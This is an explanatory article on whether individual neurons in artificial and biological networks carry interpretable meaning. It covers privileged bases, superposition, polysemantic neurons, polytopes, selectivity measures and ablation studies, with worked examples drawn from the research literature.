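This explains why the axes matter, but not why a neuron would represent one recognisable thing. *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems* (Klindt, Sanborn and colleagues, 2023) offers a partial answer. In a layer with two neurons, each image produces a pair of weighted sums, which falls into one of four quadrants. ReLU leaves the sums unchanged if both are positive and sets them to zero if both are negative. In the other two quadrants, only one neuron stays active, so it has to represent all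 the images there by itself. A network can therefore dedicate a neuron to a group of images by making every other neuron's sum negative for those images. In line with this, Klindt and colleagues found that neurons were harder to interpret if they tended to be active together with the rest of their layer.

Yamins and Nayebi (2026), in *Contravariance Theory*, proved a theorem about why the same axes recur. Suppose that, in each of two neighbouring layers, a linear map plus a constant shift converts one network's weighted sums into the other's. Then every neuron that the first network uses in the earlier layer must have a counterpart in the second network, with the same weighted sum up to a constant factor. This is because ReLU bends sharply where a neuron's weighted sum crosses zero. Each bend belongs to one neuron, and a linear map can't remove it, so the bends must occur at the same inputs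 in both networks.

Harder tasks require the network to use more neurons. If every network of a given design needs at least m neurons of a layer to solve the task, and the layer has d neurons, at least a fraction m/d of its neurons must match. If a task requires 200 of 256 neurons, at least 78% must match. Real networks never satisfy the conditions exactly, so Yamins and Nayebi also derived an approximate version. Like the matching experiments, the theorem concerns whether axes recur, not whether they have meanings people would recognise.

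### Moving the special directions

If the nonlinear function is what makes neurons special, then applying it along other directions should make those directions special instead. Bird (2025), in *The Spotlight Resonance Method*, tested this. The usual function tanh, an S-shaped curve that squeezes numbers into the range from −1 to 1, acts on each neuron separately:

σ(x) = tanh(x · e₁) e₁ + tanh(x · e₂) e₂ + …

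Bird replaced the neuron directions e₁, e₂ and so on with a rotated set, b₁, b₂ and so on. In its simplest form, the new function is

σ(x) = tanh(x · b₁) b₁ + tanh(x · b₂) b₂ + …

It measures the vector along each rotated direction, applies a squashing function to each measurement, and recombines the results into a vector. Individual neurons therefore no longer have their own nonlinear functions.

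Bird trained small networks with this function to compress images of handwritten digits or everyday objects into a few numbers and then reconstruct the images. In the main experiment, the compressed layer had 24 neurons. No activation function came just before it, so any clustering had to come from the trained weights. Bird also avoided other standard training choices that might favour particular axes.

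To find out where the activation vectors pointed, Bird swept a cone through the layer's activation space and recorded the share of vectors inside it. The cone extended about 26 degrees from its centre line. If vectors cluster around a direction, the share rises as the cone approaches it and falls as the cone moves away. The share stayed low throughout before training, but after training it peaked when the cone pointed along the rotated directions.

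In a control experiment on a network with ten neurons in this layer, Bird repeated the sweep along random directions and along the neurons. Neither sweep gave a regular signal, and Bird considered the one small peak near the neurons insignificant. Neurons in Bird's networks were therefore no more special than random directions, so the clustering around neurons in ordinary networks probably results from where designers apply the nonlinear function.

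The networks were tiny by current standards, though, and the clustering sometimes depended on their size. When there was one more evenly spaced special direction than there were neurons, the vectors clustered around those directions in larger networks but as far from them as possible in small ones. A direction that vectors cluster around also need not represent a concept. Bird did find some directions that seemed to represent one. For example, one direction had strongly negative readings for ships and aeroplanes and positive ones for frogs and horses, so it might distinguish sea and sky from woodland. But Bird picked these examples by hand and describes the labels as subjective.

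### The residual stream

In a transformer, the argument from nonlinear functions applies to MLP neurons but not to the coordinates of the residual stream, because no nonlinear function is applied to each coordinate separately. Rotating the stream and adjusting the layers' weights to match would leave the model's output essentially unchanged. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026) therefore treats the stream as having no privileged basis "to first approximation".

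In practice, some coordinates do stand out. In *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023) tentatively attributed this to Adam, the procedure that most developers use to adjust a model's weights during training. According to Anthropic's summary of the research, they confidently ruled out two other possible causes, layer normalisation (a rescaling of the stream before each part of a layer) and the limited precision of computer arithmetic.

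Adam can favour particular axes because it scales the update of each weight separately. Suppose the steepest way to reduce the error is to change two weights in the ratio 4 to 1. Plain gradient descent changes them in that ratio. Adam divides each change by the weight's typical recent change, so if the ratio has been steady, both weights move by about the same amount. Rotating the axes so that one points along the steepest direction would therefore change Adam's path, but not that of plain gradient descent. *Adam Optimizer Causes Privileged Basis in Transformer* reports that the special coordinates did not appear when a language model with 12 million parameters was trained with a plain form of gradient descent instead of Adam.

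A coordinate can stand out, for instance by having unusually large values, without being meaningful. In *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations*, de Varda, D'Elia and colleagues (November 2026) used rotations to test whether coordinates are meaningful. They studied 12 language models from six families, with up to 3 billion parameters. They compared one of the smaller models, Pythia-160M, with each of the others and with a copy trained from a different random start. For each coordinate in one model, they used some of 627 sentences to find the coordinate in the other model that correlated with it best, then measured the correlation on the remaining sentences.

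The average correlation was 0.27 with the original coordinates and 0.25 after a random rotation. The difference is small, but correlations were higher with the original coordinates in all 12 comparisons. The original coordinates also correlated more strongly with brain scans of people reading the same sentences, averaging 0.065 and 0.071 in two experiments, compared with 0.054 and 0.052 after rotation.

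To test for recognisable meaning, the group looked for the coordinate that best tracked a linguistic property, such as whether a sentence is grammatical or how pleasant people consider a word. Original coordinates outperformed rotated ones by an average of 0.02 to 0.05, depending on the property. The advantage appeared in all 12 models for grammar and in nine of 12 for emotional ratings such as pleasantness. Probes for these properties also concentrated their weights on fewer coordinates before rotation than after.

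Training produced most of the difference. In Pythia models of five sizes, the average advantage rose from 0.003 before training, too small to distinguish from zero, to 0.014 at the end, with the largest increase late in training. De Varda and colleagues suggest that Adam may be one source. Another may be that some coordinates receive most of their input from a few MLP neurons, which do have their own nonlinear function, and so come to respond to the same things. Their experiments provide no direct support for either explanation. Robinson (2025) similarly concludes that whether specialised neurons like those in the brain emerge depends on properties of training and not strictly on architecture.

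So Claim C is true of the residual stream only to a small degree. These averages combine several layers, so they don't show whether the advantage changes with depth. The experiments also leave out MLP neurons, where there is a stronger theoretical reason to expect an advantage.

### Better directions than neurons

Random directions are a low standard of comparison, so neurons can beat them without being the best directions in their layer. De Varda and colleagues also searched for the rotation whose axes best matched each target, and tested it on data they had not used in the search. It beat the original axes in every model and for every target, in most cases by much more than the original axes had beaten random ones. A single rotation fitted to all the linguistic properties at once did about as well as separate ones, so the result did not depend on fitting the axes to one property at a time.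 De Varda and colleagues add that the gap between the original axes and the best ones is much smaller in image networks.

Klindt and colleagues looked for better directions in an image network without specifying any target. They used K-means, a standard procedure that groups similar activation vectors into a chosen number of clusters, and treated the centre of each cluster as a direction. They scored each direction by the average visual similarity of its five top-activating images, using a similarity measure that itself relies on a trained network. They checked this kind of measure against human answers from the experiments by Zimmermann and colleagues. It predicted those answers moderately well for early layers but less well for later ones, so they concentrated on an early part of a ResNet-50 trained on small photographs.

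With 256 of each, the cluster directions scored higher than the neurons. This score considers only the top images, so it has the same limitation as the 2013 test. But the cluster directions also did better in a simulated version of Zimmermann and colleagues' prediction task, even when it used images with less extreme activations. Their lead in that task was largest when similarity meant sharing colours and smaller when it meant sharing a category. The evidence is therefore strongest for simple features and weaker for the abstract ones that the textbook account assigns to late neurons.

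Not every direction did well, however. When Klindt and colleagues moved gradually from one cluster centre to another, the score dropped sharply in between. Adding two neurons together usually gave a direction less interpretable than the better neuron alone, though a good fraction of pairs gave a more interpretable one. Only particular directions in the layer therefore seem to be interpretable, as Bau and colleagues had argued, but many of them lie between the neurons' axes.

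Part of the cluster directions' advantage may come from using k-means to find them. K-means groups images that the layer represents similarly, and in an early layer those are mostly images that look alike, which raises the score. The cluster directions also outscore the neurons in untrained networks, so the gap need not reflect anything the network has learned.

In the same analysis of recordings from the inferior temporal cortex of monkeys, cluster directions were again more interpretable than single cells, including in a set of 159 cells from a region that specialises in faces. The study that produced those recordings had concluded that individual cells there represent separate, interpretable features of a face. Klindt and colleagues agree that some cells may do this, but they found that combinations of cells matched such features better.

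## How one neuron can take part in many features

If many of a layer's most interpretable directions lie between its neurons, each neuron takes part in several features and should respond to a mix of things, as many neurons do. *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (Black, Sharkey and colleagues, 2022) shows a neuron in a late layer of Inception v1 that responds to dog noses and metal poles. Another, in the language model GPT-2 Medium, responds to commas in lists and to adjectives such as "small" and "tired". Researchers call such neurons polysemantic, and neurons that respond to only one thing monosemantic. Polysemantic neurons are evidence against Claim B, that single neurons encode the abstract features, but how strong that evidence is depends on why they occur.

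### Local, sparse and distributed codes

Geoffrey Hinton, James McClelland and David Rumelhart distinguished local from distributed codes in a chapter of the 1986 book *Parallel Distributed Processing*. A local code represents each thing with its own neuron, while a distributed code represents it with a pattern of activity across many shared neurons. In a sparse code, which lies between the two, only a small share of the neurons is active at any moment, so each neuron takes part in relatively few patterns.

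A layer of ten neurons that are either on or off can represent ten things with a local code, which gives each thing its own neuron. A sparse code that turns on exactly two neurons for each thing can represent 45, the number of possible pairs. If every pattern counts, the layer can represent 1,024. Unlike a local code, these codes can become ambiguous when two things appear together. For example, if neurons 1 and 2 stand for a dog, 3 and 4 for a car, 1 and 3 for a cat, and 2 and 4 for a bus, then a dog in a car turns on the same four neurons as a cat on a bus.

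Hinton and his co-authors also valued distributed codes because they can represent similar things with similar patterns. If a network learns something about chimpanzees, the changed connections also affect what it predicts about gorillas, because the two patterns share neurons. In such a code, things that share a neuron have something in common. A neuron that responds to both dog noses and metal poles needs a different explanation, because the two have nothing obvious in common.

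In the same book, Paul Smolensky compared describing a network's activity neuron by neuron with describing it pattern by pattern. The two descriptions are equivalent only in a purely linear network. Arora, Wu and colleagues still cite Smolensky in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* for the point that concepts need not line up with neurons.

### The cell that fired for Jennifer Aniston

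The extreme case of a local code is the grandmother cell, which the neuroscientist Jerome Lettvin made up for a lecture around 1969. In the strict version, the cell responds only to your grandmother, and no other cell represents her.

The most famous candidate for a neuron that represents a single thing comes from the 2005 study, led by Rodrigo Quian Quiroga, that also described the Halle Berry cell. The team recorded from epilepsy patients who had electrodes in their brains for medical reasons. One cell in a patient's hippocampus fired for varied photographs of the actress Jennifer Aniston on her own, but hardly at all for dozens of other people, animals and buildings. This is hard to reconcile with a code in which every cell responds to a large share of things.

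The next day, the cell also fired for Lisa Kudrow, Jennifer Aniston's co-star in *Friends*, so it didn't necessarily stand for Aniston. Quian Quiroga's team gave several reasons for not calling these grandmother cells. Some cells responded to more than one person, and the team could test only a tiny part of what a patient knows. The team also quickly found pictures that made cells fire, which would be very unlikely if each cell responded to just one thing.

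For example, suppose a patient knows 20,000 people and things, and a cell responds to 100 of them, or 0.5%. (Stephen Waydo and several members of the original team estimated a similar rate in 2006.) If researchers show the patient pictures of 100 of these people and things, chosen at random, the cell has a 61% chance of responding to none, a 30% chance of responding to exactly one and a 9% chance of responding to more. So about three-quarters of the cells that respond at all will respond to only one picture. Each will look like a grandmother cell, although it would also respond to 99 people and things the patient wasn't shown.

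Electrodes sample only a tiny fraction of the hippocampus, so if only one cell represented Aniston, the team would almost certainly have missed it. The recordings therefore best fit a sparse code, in which many cells respond to each person and each cell responds to many people or things.

### Three reasons for mixed responses

A neuron in an artificial network can respond to two unrelated things for at least three reasons.

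Suppose a layer with two neurons represents dogs along the direction (0.71, 0.71) and metal poles along (0.71, −0.71). Neuron 1 responds to both, but the directions are at right angles, so the strength of one feature doesn't affect the measurement of the other. Rotating the axes by 45 degrees gives each feature its own axis.

**Superposition.** If the layer has to represent a third feature, some of the features' directions must overlap, because three directions can't all be at right angles in two dimensions. A reading along one direction then also picks up part of another feature. Under the definition used in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a review from September 2026, features are in superposition if their directions overlap and a single decoder can still recover every feature to a stated accuracy. This definition depends on the angles between directions, so rotating the layer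 doesn't change whether its features are in superposition.

A neuron can become polysemantic by accident, even when the layer has enough neurons for every feature to have its own. Training starts from random weights, and two features may happen to start out strongest on the same neuron. In a 2024 study that the review describes, Lecomte and colleagues found that noise, or a training term that favours few active neurons, can then keep both features there. If each of 100 features starts on a random one of 1,000 neurons, there are 4,950 pairs of features, each with a 1 in 1,000 chance of sharing a neuron, so on average about five pairs will share one.

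In all three cases, a researcher who looks only at the neuron's top-activating inputs sees a mixture of dogs and poles. After a rotation, researchers only need to find the right axes. But if a layer has more features than neurons, no set of axes can give every feature its own, so researchers have to look for more directions than there are neurons, which is the motivation for sparse autoencoders. Accidental sharing can also make directions overlap, so overlap alone doesn't show that the layer has more features than neurons.

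### Three features in two neurons

Superposition sounds as if it should destroy information, and sometimes it does. Suppose two neurons represent three features, dog, car and banana, with directions 120 degrees apart:

- dog: (1, 0)
- car: (−0.5, 0.87)
- banana: (−0.5, −0.87)

The neurons in this example can have negative values because the ReLU comes only in the next layer. That layer measures the activation vector along each of the three directions and replaces negative results with zero.

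| Active features | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Readings for dog, car, banana | After ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 1 | 0 | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 |
| Car | −0.5 | 0.87 | −0.5, 1, −0.5 | 0, 1, 0 |
| Dog and car | 0.5 | 0.87 | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| All three | 0 | 0 | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

When one feature is active, the overlap makes the other two readings negative, ReLU sets them to zero, and the result is exact. When two are active, each lowers the other's reading by half. A more elaborate decoder could correct this, because no other combination of one or two features produces the same point. But when all three are equally active, their directions cancel out, and no decoder can distinguish this input from one with no active features.

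This matters more when features often occur together. If each of the three features is active independently on 5% of inputs, about 95% of the inputs with any active feature have exactly one, so the layer is nearly always right. If each is active half the time, only 43% of the inputs with any active feature have exactly one.

### When toy networks share neurons

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, tested whether training produces such arrangements by itself. Their data consisted of lists of features. Each feature was zero with probability S, called its sparsity, and otherwise took a random value between 0 and 1. The network had to compress the list x into a shorter list h and then reconstruct it:

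h = Wx

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

Each column of W is the direction wᵢ that the network uses for feature i, and the constants in b shift the readings. Training minimised the squared reconstruction error, with each feature's error weighted by its importance Iᵢ.

Without the ReLU, the error behaves roughly like

Σ Iᵢ(1 − ‖wᵢ‖²)² + Σ Iⱼ(wⱼ · wᵢ)²

where the second sum covers all pairs of different features. The first part is the cost of leaving features out, and it reaches zero when every direction has length 1. The second is the cost of interference, and it grows as directions overlap. In this linear version, representing more features than there are dimensions never reduces the total.

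When only one feature is active, ReLU removes negative interference by setting the affected readings to zero. A slightly negative bias b also removes small positive interference, but it weakens the real signal. The remaining errors come mostly from inputs on which several features are active, and such inputs become rare as sparsity increases.

The smallest case has two features and one dimension. Let each feature be 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise. If the network represents only one feature, it misses the other whenever it occurs, so the average squared error is p. If it represents one as +1 and the other as −1, it fails only when both are active, because they cancel out and it misses both. The average error is then 2p². With p = 0.05, sharing the dimension reduces the error from 0.05 to 0.005, and sharing is better for any p below one half. ReLU is essential, because a purely linear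 reading recovers only half of each feature's variance in this case, however rare the features are (*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*).

The results from trained networks matched this reasoning. With five features and two dimensions, a network trained on dense data represented the two most important features at right angles and did not represent the other three. At 80% sparsity it represented four features as two opposite pairs, and at 90% it arranged all five in a pentagon. The change from one arrangement to another was often abrupt.

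Because these networks had no nonlinear function in the compressed layer, its axes had no special status. Elhage and colleagues therefore added a ReLU there too, which makes it possible to ask what each neuron represents. With ten features of decreasing importance and five neurons, the best of 1,000 trained networks at each sparsity level looked like this:

| How often each feature is active | Neurons with one feature | Shared neurons | Features represented |
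|---|---|---|---|
| 50% or more | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| 20–50% | 3 | 2 | 6 |
| 15% | 2 | 3 | 7 |
| 12% | 1 | 4 | 7 |
| 5–8% | 0 | 5 | 8 |
| 4% or less | 0 | 5 | 10 |

In the last row, each feature has its own pair of neurons, and five neurons form exactly ten pairs. In the middle rows, the most important features have their own neurons, while others share neurons. A single network can therefore contain both monosemantic and polysemantic neurons, so finding a monosemantic neuron is little evidence about the rest of its layer.

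Further experiments with the toy networks suggest why the features that share a neuron are often unrelated. Features that always occurred together tended to get directions at right angles, where they couldn't interfere, while those that never occurred together tended to get opposite directions. Dog noses and metal poles could share a neuron because few photographs focus on both.

A larger layer has room for many more features than a pair of neurons does, because the number of directions that are almost at right angles grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. The tighter limit is on how many features can be active at once. According to the review, if one fixed linear map has to read every combination of up to k active features, the layer's width must grow almost as fast as the square of k. A decoder that searches for the smallest set of features that explains each activation vector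 needs a width roughly proportional to k.

Computing new features is harder than storing existing ones. Adler and Shavit (2024) studied networks that compute whether particular pairs of features are both active. If one design must handle any list of such pairs, with a fixed number of layers and limited precision, the number of outputs can grow only about as fast as the square of the width, whereas the number of features a network can store can grow exponentially with width.

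Elhage and colleagues warn that it is very unclear which of these results carry over to real networks. The hidden ReLU did not help their ten-feature network, which bypassed it where possible. They therefore trained another network to output each feature's absolute value, which does require the ReLU. Sparse features shared neurons in this network too.

### Superposition in trained networks

Researchers can count the features in a toy network because they choose them, but nobody has a complete list for a real network. According to *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a direct test would fix a list of features and a required accuracy, then show that more of those features can be recovered from a layer than the layer has dimensions. The review found no report of this result in a trained network. Nobody has measured how much of the polysemanticity in a trained network comes from rotation,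 accident or a shortage of neurons.

In 2023, however, Gurnee and colleagues found indirect evidence of superposition in the Pythia language models. They looked for neurons that respond to particular two-word phrases. Single neurons in early layers responded to a phrase but also to unrelated ones. For one phrase, the summed activations of three such neurons distinguished it almost perfectly from the other word combinations the group checked. Superposition would produce this pattern, but the researchers did not try to show that the layer held more features than neurons.

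In a toy model by Liu and colleagues (2025), error falls in proportion to 1/width, where width is the size of the layer, when features overlap heavily. They tested this prediction across open language models and found that error fell in proportion to 1/width^0.91, which is close. But they treated each token as a feature and measured overlap only in the output weights, so the result doesn't show what happens in the middle layers, where the more abstract features seem to be.

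*Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (Cammarata, October 2026) argued that superposition was the wrong explanation for neurons' mixed responses in Inception v1. Almost none of the neurons in its last layer were easy to interpret, but 99% to 100% were after later improvements to the architecture, with no change in size or training data. If a shortage of neurons had caused the mixed responses, they should have remained. This is a strong objection for that layer, although a layer full of interpretable neurons could still represent further features in overlapping directions that nobody has looked for.

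Cammarata's alternative, which the essay presents as a working hypothesis, is "recursive generalization". A neuron's meaning grows in steps, each related to the one before, until the first and last look unrelated. Superposition involves no such chain. For example, a neuron might respond to the letters "iy", then to "diy", then to "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the first and last steps would call the neuron polysemantic.

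### Are directions the wrong unit?

Rotation and superposition both rely on the assumption that a feature is a direction in activation space. Black and colleagues question this assumption because, in a nonlinear network, the effect of a direction depends on how far the activation vector extends along it.

Suppose an activation vector has length t in a fixed direction, and the next layer has one neuron with the value t and another with the value ReLU(3t − 6). Their values are 1 and 0 at t = 1, but 5 and 9 at t = 5, so the second neuron comes to have the larger value although the activation vector's direction hasn't changed. Black and colleagues saw such a change in Inception v1, which classified a photograph of a cougar as a cheetah when they scaled up a hidden layer's activations.

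"Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens" proposes polytopes as the basic unit instead of neurons or directions. Each ReLU neuron divides the space of activation vectors into a side where it is on and a side where it is off. Together, many neurons divide the space into regions called polytopes, each with its own combination of neurons that are on. Within one polytope, the later layers compute a single set of weighted sums plus constants, so a direction has a consistent effect there. Neighbouring polytopes usually have similar effects, so a feature would be a group of nearby polytopes.

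Black and colleagues tested three predictions.

- **Small regions should have one meaning even where neurons have several.** They grouped nearby activation vectors in Inception v1 and GPT-2 and found that most groups had a single theme, such as a type of animal or strings of DNA. But directions from a standard factorisation method were also largely monosemantic, so the result doesn't favour polytopes over directions.
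- **Boundaries should be denser between images of different classes than between images of the same class.** They were, by a small but statistically significant margin, and only in the trained network. The difference grew in later layers, which fits Claim A, since later layers should depend more on what an image shows and less on its exact lines and curves.
- **When researchers scale an activation vector, the predicted class should change where boundaries are dense.** This held only in part. Boundaries were densest about halfway towards zero, yet scaling vectors up also changed the class, in places with few boundaries.

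The number of polytopes grows exponentially with the number of neurons, and the group found no way to break a polytope description into features that can be understood separately. They say they are unsure whether the benefits outweigh the drawbacks. Their evidence supports the modest correction that a direction keeps its meaning only over a certain range of activations. Single neurons also have a role in the polytope description whether or not they are interpretable, because each boundary is where one particular neuron switches on or off.

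Features that seem to need more than one dimension pose another challenge. The review describes work by Engels and colleagues, who found that some language models arrange the days of the week in a circle. Replacing only the part of the activations that contained the circle changed the models' answers to questions about dates. However, a network could also produce a circle by squeezing several correlated one-dimensional features into a plane, so whether the circle is the basic unit is still disputed.

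### Do distributed codes make single neurons uninformative?

People often argue that because representations are distributed, single neurons tell us nothing. This argument is valid only if we assume that networks represent concepts with many neurons, that each of those neurons must therefore respond to many unrelated things, and that a neuron with unrelated responses carries no usable information.

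Networks generally spread their activity over many neurons. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many MLP neurons 23 open language models must keep on each token to avoid raising their prediction error by more than 2.9%. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number of neurons rose about twentyfold. There are exceptions for particular concepts, such as the spider neuron in CLIP. The measurement also counts the neurons needed for a whole prediction, which may involve many concepts.

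A feature can be spread over many neurons without any of them being polysemantic, that is, responding to unrelated things. For example, a network could represent dogs with 100 neurons that each respond only to dogs. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) found something closer to this for facts. Making a language model get a fact wrong usually required changing many neurons, but those neurons generally represented concepts related to the fact.

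Even a neuron that responds to unrelated things carries information. Black and colleagues imagine a neuron A that responds to cat ears, car wheels and clock faces, and a neuron B that responds to dog noses, dumbbells and car wheels. If an image shows one of 1,000 equally common things, knowing that A is active narrows the possibilities to three, and knowing that B is also active leaves only the car wheel.

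A neuron's effect can also be simpler than the list of inputs that activate it. Shone and Dunlap describe a neuron in Llama 3.1 8B that is active for questions about a password-cracking program and about the author of the fourth Gospel. The topics are unrelated, but in both cases the neuron contributes the word "John", as in John the Ripper and John the Evangelist. In the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less.

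When a network uses a distributed code, activity in a polysemantic neuron is not enough to show that a particular concept is present. Failing to find a neuron for a concept doesn't show that the network lacks it, and a list of labels for a layer's neurons may leave out many of the layer's features. But the neurons in the triangle of dog, car and banana still have definite roles. Setting neuron 2 to zero leaves a dog's reading unchanged and makes a car and a banana impossible to tell apart.

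## What a neuron's responses do and do not show

A researcher can study a neuron by watching when it fires (when its activation is clearly above zero) or by changing its activation and watching what the network does. The two methods can give different answers. The label "cat neuron" may refer to any of four claims, and each needs its own evidence.

| Statement | Evidence it requires |
|---|---|
| The neuron fires for cats | Its activations on a large and varied set of cats |
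| It fires only for cats | Its activations on a large and varied set of everything else |
| The network uses it to recognise cats | A change in the network's answer when a researcher changes the neuron's activation but not the image |
| The network needs it to recognise cats | A failure to recognise cats when a researcher removes the neuron |

Claim B, that single neurons encode the abstract features, is mostly about the first two statements. The other two are about whether the network uses the encoding. A neuron could fire for all cats and nothing else and still go unused if the next layer's weights on it are zero.

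A network can also use a neuron without needing it. Suppose two neurons each have an activation of 1 for cats and 0 for everything else, and the next layer classifies an image as a cat when their sum is above 0.5. Switching one of them on for a photo of a dog makes the network classify it as a cat, so the network uses that neuron. But switching it off for a photo of a cat changes nothing, because the other neuron's activation is still above 0.5. Conversely, a network may need a neuron to recognize cats even though the neuron isn't specific to them, such as one that responds to fur.

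### Measuring selectivity

Selectivity is how much more strongly a neuron responds to one category than to others. Researchers measure it in several ways, which can disagree about the same neuron. Take 1,000 photos, 50 of them of cats, and a neuron with only three levels of activation:

| Activation | Cats | Other photos |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 0 |
| 4 | 30 | 95 |
| 0 | 10 | 855 |

To use this neuron as a cat detector, we have to choose a threshold. The table below compares a high threshold of 5 with a low threshold of 1.

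| Measure | Definition | Threshold 5 | Threshold 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precision | Share of the photos above the threshold that show cats | 100% | 30% |
| Hit rate, or recall | Share of all cats that are above the threshold | 20% | 80% |
| False-positive rate | Share of all other photos that are above the threshold | 0% | 10% |
| Informedness | Hit rate minus false-positive rate | 0.2 | 0.7 |

The ten top-activating photos all show cats, so someone who looks only at them would not see that the neuron misses 80% of the cats at that threshold. Precision also depends on how common cats are. If half of the 1,000 photos showed cats and the hit rate and false-positive rate stayed the same, precision at the low threshold would be 89% instead of 30%.

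The class selectivity index needs no threshold. It compares the neuron's average activation for its favourite class, μ_max, with its average for all other classes, μ_rest:

selectivity = (μ_max − μ_rest) / (μ_max + μ_rest)

The index is 0 if the neuron responds equally to every class and 1 if it responds to only one. Here the neuron's average response is 4.4 to cats and 0.4 to the other photos, so the index is 4.0/4.8 = 0.83. But averaging over many classes can hide a strong response to a second class. In a dataset with 1,000 classes, a neuron that responds equally to cats and buses and to nothing else has an index of 0.998.

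### Are there object detectors?

*Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs* (Gale, Martin and colleagues, 2020) compared these measures on about 5,200 neurons from the last three hidden layers of AlexNet, using the 721,536 ImageNet photos that the network classified correctly. No neuron passed the strictest test, which was for a grandmother neuron, one that responds more strongly to every member of a category than to anything else. The neuron that came closest responded more strongly to 8% of the monarch butterfly photos than to any photo of something else.

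More lenient measures made the same layers look very selective. In the last hidden layer, 1,487 of the 2,239 neurons tested had a selectivity index above 0.9. One neuron in the layer before it had an index of 0.92, and 59 of the 60 photos that activated it most showed monarch butterflies. A rule from 2015 would count this neuron as a butterfly detector because it requires only 75% of the top 60 images to show the same thing. But the dataset contained 1,241 photos of monarchs, so the top 60 included fewer than 5% of them, and 72 did not activate the neuron at all.

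Gale and colleagues also report that more than 99% of the photos above the threshold with the highest informedness (0.82) did not show monarchs. Only about one photo in 580 shows a monarch, so even if a threshold let through every monarch and just 10% of the other photos, 98% of the photos above it would be false alarms. An informedness of 0.82 means that the neuron would classify about 91% of the photos correctly if half of them showed monarchs.

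By that standard, it does better than a neuron that other researchers accept as a detector. In *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*, Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020) describe an aeroplane neuron in a network trained to recognise scenes such as airfields and hangars, without any label for aeroplanes. It was 85.6% accurate on ImageNet photos, with aeroplanes and other objects weighted equally. So part of the disagreement is about how good a detector has to be, which Gale and colleagues accept is a question of terminology. The missed butterflies are the stronger part of their case, since the proportion missed does not depend on how rare butterflies are.

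They also examined the three neurons that scored highest for buses in three other networks under Network Dissection, the method that compares neurons with labelled images. All three responded more to buses on average, but none reached 75% precision. This test slightly understates their precision, because ImageNet gives each photo a single label, so a bus in the background of a photo labelled as something else counts as a false alarm.

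Some neurons in other networks do pass the strictest test. In 2014, Jeffrey Bowers, a psychologist who also worked on the AlexNet study, and several colleagues trained small recurrent networks, which process a sequence one item at a time and retain information about earlier items. Networks that had to recall a series of words developed neurons that responded only to one particular letter or word, while networks that saw one word at a time did not. The group attributes this to distributed codes becoming ambiguous when several items are active at once, as with the dog in a car and the cat on a bus. AlexNet has to name only one object per photo, so it has less need for a separate neuron for each object. But the recurrent networks were also far smaller than AlexNet, and Gale and colleagues note that size could explain the difference.

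### Deleting one neuron at a time

Selectivity measures cannot show whether a network's performance depends on a neuron. Researchers test this with ablation, which usually means setting the neuron's activation to zero for every input and measuring how much worse the network performs.

Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, asked whether the most selective neurons are also the most important. They trained one network on handwritten digits, one on CIFAR-10 (small photos in ten classes) and one on ImageNet. They calculated each neuron's class selectivity index, then deleted the neurons one at a time to see whether deleting more selective neurons raised the network's error more.

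Removing neurons with higher class selectivity did not tend to cause more damage. In the digit network, the rank correlation between selectivity and damage was only 0.095. In the CIFAR-10 network it was −0.428, so the more selective neurons tended to matter less. Nearly all of this negative correlation came from early layers, while later layers showed no relationship. Class selectivity increased with depth, so it was a poor guide to importance even in the layers where it was highest.

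The same study found that dependence on a few neurons can be a sign that a network will do poorly on new images. Networks trained on shuffled labels, which they could only memorise, lost accuracy faster than normal ones as more neurons were deleted. Among 200 networks trained on the correct CIFAR-10 labels, the five that did best on new images withstood deletions better than the five that did worst.

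The study measured how selectively neurons respond to classes, not how easy the neurons are to interpret, so easily interpreted neurons could still matter more than confusing ones. For example, a neuron that responds to wheels would be easy to interpret and could be very useful, but it would have a low class selectivity index because cars, buses and bicycles all have wheels. Morcos and colleagues say it is unclear whether their result extends from classes to other features.

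A second problem is that they measured damage across all classes together. *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* repeated the experiment and measured each class separately. One neuron in the last convolutional layer of an AlexNet trained on 365 kinds of scene responded to beds. Deleting it lowered overall accuracy only from 50.6% to 50.4%, but accuracy fell by 23 percentage points for youth hostels and 15 for bedrooms. Such losses barely change the overall figure, because a fall of 23 points in one class out of 365 lowers the average by 0.06 points. Deleting a waterfall neuron lowered accuracy for the waterfall class by 50 points. For more than half of the neurons in the layer, deleting the neuron lowered accuracy by over 10 points in at least one class.

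The two studies agree about the overall effect, as deleting more selective neurons again did less damage to total accuracy. But it did more damage to accuracy on the worst-affected class. Picking the worst of 365 classes will produce some large drops by chance, so the researchers also deleted random directions as a control. Deleting neurons caused larger drops in the worst-affected class than deleting random directions, both in AlexNet and in a late layer of an 18-layer ResNet. This is also evidence for Claim C, that neurons are more meaningful than random directions, and unlike the earlier evidence, it comes from measuring how neurons affect the network's output.

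Training also affects how much a network depends on any one neuron. When the researchers applied dropout to this layer, switching off a random share of its neurons at each training step, the information about each class spread over more neurons. Deleting any one of them then did much less harm, but single neurons in the preceding layer became more important.

### Deleting small groups of neurons

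If several neurons carry the same information, deleting one of them will have little effect even if the network relies on that information. *Ablation Studies in Artificial Neural Networks* (2019) reports such redundancy. It also reports that some neurons mattered for most classes, some only for particular classes and some not at all. Deleting neurons in groups partly solves the problem of redundancy.

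Bau and colleagues did this with VGG-16, a deeper network trained on the same 365 kinds of scene. They deleted each of the 512 neurons in its last convolutional layer in turn and ranked them by how much this reduced the network's ability to tell ski resorts from other scenes. The top four responded to snow, mountains, houses and trees. They chose the neurons using training images and then tested groups of them on new images, so the effect could not have been exaggerated by choosing and testing neurons on the same images.

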